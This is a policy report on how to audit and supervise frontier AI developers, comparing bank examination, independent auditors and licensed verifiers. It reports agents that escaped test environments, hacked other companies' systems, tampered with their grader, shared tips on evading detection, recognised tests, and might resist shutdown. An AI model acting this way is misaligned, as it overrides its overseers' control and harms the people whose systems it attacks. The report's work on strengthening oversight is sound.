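# Auditing frontier AI developers: supervisory models, confidential access and graduated sanctions

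## What it means to audit an AI developer

An audit of an AI developer is an outside check of the company's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard, using information that is not public. This report concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the state of the art, so the group's membership changes as the technology advances.

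Accountants audit the financial statements of large companies, and government examiners inspect banks from the inside, but AI developers face nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Scholars and policy researchers have proposed several ways to change this, and their proposals tend to borrow from older institutions such as bank supervision and financial auditing.

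### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure a capability, such as skill at hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. A developer that finds its model too good at hacking might train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public, and one that finds bad behaviour might postpone the release. Brundage and colleagues also apply the word to measurements of organisations, but keeping it for tests of models makes it easier to see what an audit adds.

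Evaluations are limited even at measuring what they are designed to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that results may reveal little about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that his field is losing the ability to learn how models act when they believe nobody is watching.

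Even a perfect model evaluation would leave most of the company unexamined. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and they warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one component.

Suppose a developer claims to keep its model weights secure. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it. Ordinary evaluations of the model cannot test the claim, because the model may answer every question safely even if a thousand employees can access its weights. An auditor would examine the company instead. She might compare the list of people allowed to copy the weights with the access logs, interview the engineers who run the machines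 and hire a team to try to steal the weights.

Brundage and colleagues call this part of the work verification, which means confirming a specific claim. Their definition of an audit also includes judging the company's practices against a relevant standard. A developer that describes its locks truthfully might still fall short of that standard because the locks are too weak for what they guard.

Audit findings can also go out of date. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An auditor who visited on one day could confirm that the clusters existed and that few people had access, but her finding would not cover the following month, when a manager under deadline might grant fifty exceptions to the access limits. Brundage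 and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps adjusting its models and the software around them. They would have audit findings lapse once the assumptions behind them fail, and would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

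Supervision is continuing government oversight that combines powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Even a private auditor who came back every week and found the fifty exceptions could only report them, and perhaps publish the report, whereas a supervisor could tell the company to withdraw them.

### What outsiders cannot see

Developers already publish a good deal about their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

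Much of what the documents can leave out concerns models that are not available to the public. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and that tests of the public product would miss these. The gap widens as companies use their models to build the next ones. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei says that companies across the industry, including Anthropic, are starting to do this.

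Published test results are also hard to check. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a "system card" with evaluation results, but NPR found that the details of how the company reached them can be scant. A reader may be unable to tell how the test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outside evaluators see more, but on the developer's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. It got four, and it cut the scope of its work. Several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard stating that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a technical report whose thirty authors found that developers almost never give outside testers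 a model's weights, so testers must work through the developer's own interface and reveal their questions to the developer.

Security practice raises a different difficulty because developers have a good reason to keep it secret. Publishing a full account of their defences would help thieves. Developers likewise withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues grant that companies could disclose more than they do, but argue that transparency alone cannot settle whether to trust a developer when many of the relevant facts should stay confidential. Somebody has to examine those facts in private and report a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

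Auditing a developer also means examining the decisions it makes while training a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the first long stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen the protection of its weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He may well be right, but outsiders have only his statement to rely on. If Anthropic had weighed the same concerns and started in November anyway, outsiders would probably have heard nothing. Brundage and colleagues worry about this kind of decision because a company racing to release a model has reason to press its safety staff for a narrower review or an early sign-off.

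One episode suggests that the worry about omission is more than theoretical. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about its own agents taking over a German programming wiki. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection. Outside researchers revealed the episode after inspecting the public website, but they could not have found a similar one on a company's internal network.

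There is some evidence that outsiders with better access find useful things. Brundage and colleagues cite tests that the British and American government AI institutes ran before certain releases, which found safety problems that the developers then addressed. This evidence is modest and concerns finished models, so it gives little indication of how well an outside check of security or training decisions would work.

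### Rules, supervision and enforcement

A rule states in advance what a company must or must not do. Amodei, for example, has proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. Such rules suit conduct that a legislator can define and an inspector can recognise. "Adequate" protection of model weights is harder to write into a rule because it depends on who wants to steal them and how much more skilled the thieves have become since the rule was last revised.

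Supervision relies on judgement. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and non-resident fellow at the Brookings Institution, describes how it works in American banking. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies place teams inside the banks they oversee. These examiners meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. They assess how well the bank's leaders manage risk, which is different from checking that the paperwork is complete. They can also compel the bank to correct a weakness.

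In November 2026 one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use generative AI and agents. It gives examiners factors to weigh, such as whether the bank could reverse a system's action and how much the system may do on its own. Unlike a rule, it creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In one of the framework's examples, a simple agent with authority to initiate transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A rule that set stricter requirements for more sophisticated models could therefore apply them to the less risky system.

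Enforcement is the use of legal power to compel or punish, through orders, fines or the loss of permission to operate. Without it, a supervisor can only advise. In May 2026 the White House was considering a scheme for officials to examine new models before release, without necessarily being able to block them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that "merely reviewing a model without consequence" falls short of meaningful oversight. Supervisors with enforcement powers do not always use them, however. Hughes, who favours the banking model, admits that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger and then failed to act effectively.

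A rule might allow only named staff to copy a model's weights. An examiner would notice that the list of staff had tripled since the spring and ask why. If the company refused to shorten the list, the regulator could fine it or stop it from training its next model until it complied.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software. The evaluation nonprofit METR later investigated the attack. The agents went after systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system grading them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had escaped their test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems, according to Crosman's August 2026 article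 *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*.

The setting of these attacks mattered as much as their scale to the debate about audits. The agents in this year's attacks were being tested for hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The harm came from the developers' own testing, so a check on finished products at release would come too late. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and by August there were examples.

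On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with standing access to its staff and systems. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), and Nolan adds that they may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei also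 asked governments to make such arrangements official and, Hughes reports, cited bank supervision as the precedent.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered the same day, "We will do the same," in a post reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In mid-September Anthropic announced its first embedded team, from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. In October OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and was disputing a claim by two dismissed employees that they lost their jobs because of their contact with outside evaluators.

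The pledges resemble bank examination in placing an outsider inside the company, but they lack most of its other features. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can compel it to change. An embedded evaluator is there at the developer's invitation and can only report findings. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks how the evaluators would be selected and suggests that the proposal may serve to head off regulation.

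Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly addressed that complaint. The essay, published on 30 November, reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and outlined a law that would require both embedded evaluators and outside testing and auditing. The law would also let a public authority block a model it judged unsafe. Congress had passed little on AI by then, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change once Democrats took control of both chambers in January.

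Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) collects responses from several unconvinced critics. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made the more basic objection that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so approving models case by case could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

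This second objection applies strongly to any scheme that certifies models as safe, but less so to an audit of conduct. An auditor can establish whether a company restricted access to its weights, reported its incidents and ran the tests it said it ran, even if no one can predict what the model will do next year. An audit cannot settle the harder question of whether such good conduct is enough to keep the risk tolerable.

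### The decisions that a designer faces

Turning the pledges of 2026 into a working system requires a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. Who audits: government examiners, private auditors, verifiers whom a government licenses, or an industry body that makes binding rules for its members under government oversight.
2. What conduct to require of every developer. An auditor can find a failure only against some baseline.
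3. Which records, models and staff the auditor may reach, and how much confidence an audit with that access can support.
4. Which findings stay between the auditor and the company, and which the public gets to read.
5. Whether to grade each developer, and what should go into the grade.
6. How penalties rise from a private warning to fines and the loss of permission to operate.
7. How to keep auditors independent of the companies they check, and skilled enough to understand what they see.

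California's new laws on AI verifiers, the White House accord and the bills before Congress each settle only some of these points.

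## Option one: a government supervisor modelled on bank examination

A government agency could audit frontier developers directly, using staff who know each company from the inside. Most scholars who propose this use American bank supervision as their model. Federal officials have examined banks since the Civil War, so there is a long record of what the method achieves and where it fails.

### How American bank supervision works

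A company in the United States needs a charter to take deposits from the public as a bank. The charter is a licence from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and a bank that holds one must accept examination as a condition of being in business. An examiner can therefore read the bank's files without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

Three federal agencies divide the work. The OCC examines national banks, the Federal Reserve examines bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines most of the rest. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, thought this arrangement was messy. According to American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, he would stay in the job only if Roosevelt supported an overhaul that would have put the Fed alone in charge,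 but the three agencies still share the task.

Most banks undergo a full on-site examination about once a year, though small banks in good condition can go 18 months between examinations. At the largest banks, examination is effectively continuous. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies.

The teams spend much of their time reading. A large bank sends its supervisors figures on its business lines and risks, some daily and others monthly or quarterly. The team plans its year around this material and picks a few subjects, such as lending to property developers, to examine more closely. Its members also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists. An examiner might ask a head of trading how she concluded that a position was safe, and then ask for the memo she relied on. The bank still decides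 what to trade. The examiner checks whether it has a sound way of making such decisions, and digs into the underlying data mainly when the answers look incomplete or misleading.

Examiners give their conclusions privately to the bank's managers and directors, in meetings and in letters that may list weaknesses the bank has to correct. Customers and shareholders normally don't see these conclusions.

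The OCC keeps staff permanently at the offices of large banks, whereas British supervisors mostly work from their own offices but can still demand a bank's documents. The desks and badges that Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators are therefore a less important part of the banking model than they seem.

Supervision is more than checking compliance. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, reject the Federal Reserve's view that regulation means the rules and supervision means making sure banks obey them. The rules are deliberately broad. The legal standard is that banks be "safe and sound", for instance, and examiners work out much of what that means case by case. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue that bankers manage the everyday risks while the government keeps control of the residual risk, the losses that would fall on the public if a bank's own defences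 failed. Bankers and the government use supervision to argue over who is responsible for what.

Bank examiners can question banks about a new risk without first making a rule, and they recently did so with AI. In October 2026 the three federal agencies were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, whether people still took part in key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. Cyprus Mail's *Banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI risks* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, adds that the agencies were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists the six headings of the OCC's November framework for examiners, which run from the actions a bank authorises an agent to perform to the testing that shows its controls still work. An agency that could act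 only by making rules would have had to draft a text, invite comments and prepare to defend it in court before it could ask these questions.

Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a February conference, summarises two economic studies of whether bank supervision helps. According to one, supervisors typically identify a troubled bank before it fails, and examinations make banks recognise their losses sooner. Earlier intervention also reduces what the FDIC spends on failed banks, but it tightens credit. The other study found that examiners' ratings reflect public data but add some information that the public data lack, and that on-site examinations and proximity to the bank make this information more valuable. These findings are encouraging for proposals to put examiners inside AI companies, although the examiners in the study were judging banks, which their agencies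 have understood for generations.

Barr (2025), in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, cites research finding that more closely supervised banks were safer than their peers and just as profitable. Barr is a Federal Reserve governor who used to run its supervision, so he has a stake in the answer. There is also plenty of contrary evidence. After several banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in the spring of 2023, a congressional subcommittee held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision". Tarullo (2026), who also served on the Federal Reserve's board, calls the title revealing.

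### The proposals for AI

The fullest proposal is *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In the academic article on which the essay is based, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should supervise an industry only when no other kind of regulation can do the job, when the job matters more than the danger of trusting officials with so much discretion, and when supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions.

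He argues that other kinds of regulation would fail because AI changes so fast that fixed rules soon become outdated or irrelevant. Supervisors can watch, learn and intervene only when they find something wrong. Showing that supervision could succeed is harder, because Westover and Sheffield's objection to approving models case by case applies equally to government officials.

In place of a bank charter, Wills proposes a law that would forbid a company to train a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. The company would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them, interview employees at all levels and sit in on internal meetings. They would also learn of unannounced models the company was using internally.

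Wills expects the supervisors to make little use of their powers at first, and to begin by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. The plan is appealing because it lets government build up expertise before it has to decide anything difficult. But Wills wrote before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, when he could still describe the most serious risks as speculative. A supervisor created now would probably have to make its first difficult decisions while it was still hiring.

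Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, took the idea to a wider audience in a Wall Street Journal commentary of 18 May that proposed a supervisor for AI risk. Conti-Brown also co-wrote the history of bank supervision discussed above. *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post that attacks the proposal, quotes its main passages. The professors argue that banks are too complex for legislation alone to govern, too important to leave to the market and "too dynamic for one-time approval", and that the leading AI laboratories are similar. The objection to one-time approval is aimed at the common suggestion of an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves a drug before it goes on sale. Unlike a drug, a developer's models change after approval.

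The professors also suggest that industry fees could fund the agency, much as fees from banks fund the OCC. Under their proposal, the Senate would confirm the agency's leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure. This protection might not hold, because the experts who write a finding are only partly insulated if the president can dismiss the head of the agency over it.

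Hughes, writing in the Financial Times in September, would likewise create a new body, which he suggests calling an AI supervision office. He wants its examiners to be present from the earliest stages of designing a model and to run stress tests. The largest American banks must show each year that they could survive a severe recession, and Hughes says that the Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret so that banks cannot rehearse. (The Fed has usually published each scenario before the banks report their results, so the tests are less of a surprise than he suggests.) An AI developer would face a scenario its staff had never seen, for example one in which its system had taken control of an electricity grid, a payment network or a transport system. The company would have to prove that its staff could override the system by hand or switch it off.

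This drill is the most original of the borrowed features because it tests the company's staff. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well during it, but the drill shows whether an engineer can revoke an agent's credentials at three in the morning. An agent that cooperates with a drill may still resist a real shutdown, so a smooth drill could leave everyone too confident.

In a more intensive form of supervision, the agency receives information continuously and assigns each company a dedicated team of examiners. In the United States, only nuclear power and the largest financial firms receive anything like this, because it is expensive. Five conditions help explain why those two industries do: companies have strong reasons to game a predictable check, they are hard to understand from outside, their condition can deteriorate between annual visits, an accident would be very damaging,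 and there are few enough companies for the government to afford it. Frontier AI meets all five conditions fairly well, including the last, since only three to six American companies work at the frontier.

For the daily work of supervision, an AI company resembles a bank more than a nuclear plant, although nuclear power looks like the closer precedent because its accidents are physical and frightening. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors in offices at the plants, where they can walk over and look at a pump. An examiner at an AI company would mostly need documents, logs and conversations, many of which she can get from her own office. AI companies, like banks, also change their business constantly, while a nuclear plant may run the same design for decades.

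### Supervising the company rather than the model

Bank examiners supervise companies, whereas proposals for AI often focus on models or uses. A law might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or every use of AI in hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should follow the banking approach and apply to large AI developers, whichever models they build and however their customers use them.

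Much of what an auditor would want to examine, such as the locks on a data centre, is not specific to any one model. If a rule applied only when a company released a model, an examiner might have no right to ask about these things.

A threshold based on the computing power used in training may also start to cover university laboratories as chips become cheaper, even if it first covered only the richest companies. A large developer could stay below it by training a smaller model and using more computing power each time the model answers a question. A threshold based on company size avoids both problems but would miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier developers, suggests shared supervisory services and rules in proportion to capability, so that smaller developers could bear the cost.

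Wills's plan would supervise any company that trains a large enough model, but the supervisor would then look at the whole company. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the agency can revise the threshold without new legislation.

### Where banks and AI developers differ

Banks accept supervision in exchange for government support, and AI developers receive no similar support. The FDIC repays insured depositors when a bank fails, and the Federal Reserve lends to sound banks that run short of cash. Because the government stands behind the banks, it has an obvious claim to inspect them. Conti-Brown and Vanatta put this guarantee near the centre of their theory and argue that deposit insurance, which arrived with the New Deal, made the public commitment definitive.

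Advocates can reply that the public bears the residual risk of AI even if it has guaranteed nothing. If an escaped agent shuts down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients are harmed. Wills also points to supervision in aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, none of which depends on deposit insurance. Even in banking, federal examiners worked for some seventy years before the FDIC existed. But Conti-Brown and Vanatta judge that the supervisors of the early twentieth century tried to manage the residual risk and failed, which weakens the precedent.

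The missing bargain is a more serious problem for the supervisor's leverage. A bank that loses its deposit insurance soon loses its depositors, so banks rarely defy their examiners for long. An AI developer would risk losing only its permission to train, which it might seek in another country. *Who Can Say No?* says the comparison with bank supervisors fails at national borders for this kind of reason. The paper favours starting with contracts while legislators write the law, but acknowledges that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work somewhere the contract does not apply. To discourage this, it proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers require supervision before supplying money, insurance or computing power. Even then, it expects the arrangement to bind only willing companies. A statute could go further by making supervision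 a condition of selling to American customers, although this would not deter a developer that kept its best models for itself.

Banks are also easier to measure than AI developers. A bank with $100 billion in loans and other assets and $92 billion in deposits and other debts has $8 billion of capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. If it loses $5 billion on bad loans, $3 billion of capital remains. The banker and the examiner may disagree about how many loans have gone bad, but they agree on what they are trying to calculate. Nuclear engineers have a comparable measure, an estimate of how often a reactor core might be damaged. Nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI model, so a supervisor cannot calculate how far a developer falls short of safe.

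Supporters of supervision argue that if nobody can state the safe level in advance, fixed rules will work even less well than judgement, so the flexible method is better for an immature science. They are right about the rules, but judgement also improves through correction. A bank examiner who is too lenient will eventually see a bank fail and learn from it. An AI examiner might approve bad practices for years without any visible consequence, and she would find it hard to defend a strict finding against a company that called it guesswork. Until someone finds a better measure, she will be best able to defend findings about conduct that she can check.

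The United States has thousands of banks, so an examiner can check whether one bank's losses are unusual by comparing it with hundreds of similar ones, and economists can study what happens when one group faces stricter examiners than another. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a weakness they all share might look normal. As advocates of supervision point out, the small number also makes it affordable, and the fair comparison may be with the eight giant bank holding companies that had their own Federal Reserve teams. Those teams could compare findings with one another, and AI examiners could do the same by studying one subject, such as the monitoring of internal agents, at every developer at once.

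Bank supervisors began comparing banks with one another in earnest after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that they had studied each bank closely but missed dangers building up across the system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that frontier AI has a structurally analogous problem, with correlated risk building up inside developers, and proposes buffers and a shared channel for reporting problems. It claims only a structural analogy and says the tools need to be adapted. Still, correlated risk is one of the better reasons for a single public supervisor. If three developers all relied on the same flawed method of monitoring their agents, a private auditor working for one of them would probably not find out that the others used it too.

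AI supervision differs from bank examination in two further ways that have no good answer yet. First, the FDIC can close a failed bank on a Friday and give depositors access to their money by Monday, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them. Second, *Who Can Say No?* warns that a frontier system may be able to read an examiner's check and plan around it, which a loan cannot do. Both differences are reasons to examine a developer early, during training, but they don't show that early examination would be enough.

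### The dangers of discretion

Wills lists several risks of his own proposal. Officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily or from bias, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of law. Companies may struggle to know what the supervisor wants. An overzealous supervisor could block useful inventions. A supervisor could also be too deferential and let dangerous ones through, especially if its staff hope to move to a company that pays far more. Its remit might grow so broad that the gravest risks get too little attention. An agency that holds the secrets of every leading developer would also be an attractive target for hackers.

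The complaint about the rule of law has a long history in banking. In a 2020 speech quoted by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". They see supervision as an uneasy truce between strict rules and unlimited government power. Written reasons and a right of appeal would make such discretion more acceptable in AI, but would slow supervision somewhat.

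Without a supervisor, officials may still exercise discretion, but with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites two legal scholars who find this kind of presidential control less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. A statutory supervisor would at least have a defined job and known powers.

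Even people who want an agency disagree about how broad its job should be. Hughes thinks American legislators failed to regulate social media because they tried to address everything from teenagers' mental health to misinformation. He wants Congress to begin with model safety and leave the rest for later. Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency that also promotes competition and protects personal data, since rules for a few frontier companies would not address those problems. Such an agency might be valuable, but it would be a poor place for examiners who need to concentrate on a few companies and a few very large risks. Wills's worry about an expanding remit also supports a narrower agency.

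*Experts Everywhere* objects on security grounds that AI software is too important to share with a government notorious for losing data to Chinese spies and for leaks by its own employees. The risk is real, but it depends on what the examiners take away with them. If they inspected model weights on the company's own machines and took no copies, a thief who broke into the agency would find only reports about the weights. Those reports could still be dangerous if they described a flaw that the company had yet to fix.

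The same blog post takes the bank failures of 2023 as proof that resident examiners are useless, arguing that supervisors missed the banks' elementary mistake of borrowing for short periods while lending for long ones. The failures are weaker evidence than the post claims, because failures that supervisors prevent do not make the news, and the research on the Columbia slides suggests that examiners usually do notice trouble. Hughes concedes that supervisors noticed a danger and did too little. That failure points to a remedy other than better access, which would not have helped an examiner who already knew about the problem but lacked the nerve or the backing to act on it. Hughes wants the AI office to hire people who understand the technology and are bold enough to use their powers.

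How boldly supervisors act depends partly on politics. Hughes notes that some administrations have tried to replace supervisors' discretion with checklists. Barr warned in November 2025 of pressure to cut back examiner coverage, dilute the rating systems and redefine what counts as unsafe. In a June 2026 speech titled *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, he said this was "coming to pass". Bank supervision has had more than 160 years to establish itself, whereas a new AI office would have a few dozen examiners to oversee some of the world's richest companies, and the next Congress could cut its budget.

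## Option two: private auditors, licensed verifiers or an industry body

Private organisations could do most of the auditing and charge the industry for it. They would not depend on Congress for a budget, and they could pay engineers closer to what AI companies pay. The main proposals are for a profession of independent auditors, a market of government-licensed verifiers, or an industry body that regulates its own members. All three still need government backing, because no private auditor can force an unwilling developer to open its files.

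### A profession of independent auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar auditing profession for AI. The auditors could be businesses or nonprofits, and would work for developers under contract. A large professional firm might lead an audit and hire specialists for parts of it, such as a team that understands biological weapons, but it would take responsibility for the whole audit.

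The auditors would assess a developer against the law, international standards, good industry practice and the developer's own promises. These currently give auditors little to judge a developer against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations generally require a developer to have safety policies but demand little of their content.

Someone would also have to oversee the auditors. American accountants largely regulated themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can bar a firm from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, approves the PCAOB's standards.

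Brundage and colleagues recommend an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body could pay more than the civil service does, but the government would have the final say on its standards. Its inspectors might give a second team of auditors the same access as the first and see whether they reached the same conclusion. If an audit was shoddy, the body could fine the auditor or revoke its accreditation. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove the board, so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

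These penalties fall on auditors. A developer that failed its audit would face only what its customers, investors and insurers chose to do, unless a law or government contract required it to pass. Some developers have little to fear from customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling its models.

Insurers may not supply much pressure either. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that insurers tried for decades to make their clients' computers more secure. They have succeeded only in the past several years, mostly by insisting on old precautions such as prompt software updates. The pool of private insurers for nuclear power offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Insurers could probably make an AI developer fix its worst habits,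 but they are less likely to work out what it should do about a catastrophic risk.

The developer would normally choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want an alternative, such as a levy on the whole industry. They also worry that fear of lawsuits will deter auditors from taking the work. A small firm whose report lowered a developer's share price might be sued and be unable to afford the legal fees, even if it won. It might therefore turn down the most dangerous systems, where an audit would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the law protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

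### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private firms more power than an auditor has. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy the service the paper describes.

In the licensed-verifier scheme, a government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them. Each verifier sets detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and can collect fines if the government authorises it to. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that a developer in good standing with its verifier would be in good standing with the government, while a developer without a verifier would face penalties.

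Hadfield and Clark illustrate the scheme with biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would judge each applicant for a licence by whether its tests justified high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence, and would re-examine the licensed companies often in the early years. They would start with this general principle and could add specific measurements as the science improved.

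The verifiers would compete for clients on cost and efficiency. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, states that they would not compete on how well they protected the public, because all of them would have to achieve the government's required result to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition will attract investment in developing better checks. A verifier that built software to read every agent's logs overnight might satisfy the government more cheaply than a rival that sent ten inspectors.

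This works well for self-driving cars, one of their other examples, because a government can count crashes and see whether one verifier's clients have more than their share, but nobody can count the attacks that a frontier model nearly made possible. Thomas argues that the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests to learn whether the verifiers' results were valid, which would duplicate the verifiers' work. Hadfield answers that governments can judge performance without knowing the right way to achieve it. That argument is persuasive for crashes but doubtful for catastrophes that have not happened.

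The small number of frontier developers is a further problem. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies, but in frontier AI it might have as many verifiers to oversee as developers. Suppose five developers shared three verifiers. A verifier with two clients would lose perhaps half its revenue if one left, so it would be reluctant to fail either. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market. They suggest capping each verifier's market share and making it easy for developers to switch verifiers, but neither measure would create more clients.

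A government might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence, because all of the verifier's clients would need a replacement at once and the remaining verifiers might have no staff to spare. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four giant accounting firms were left, and the loss of another became hard to accept.

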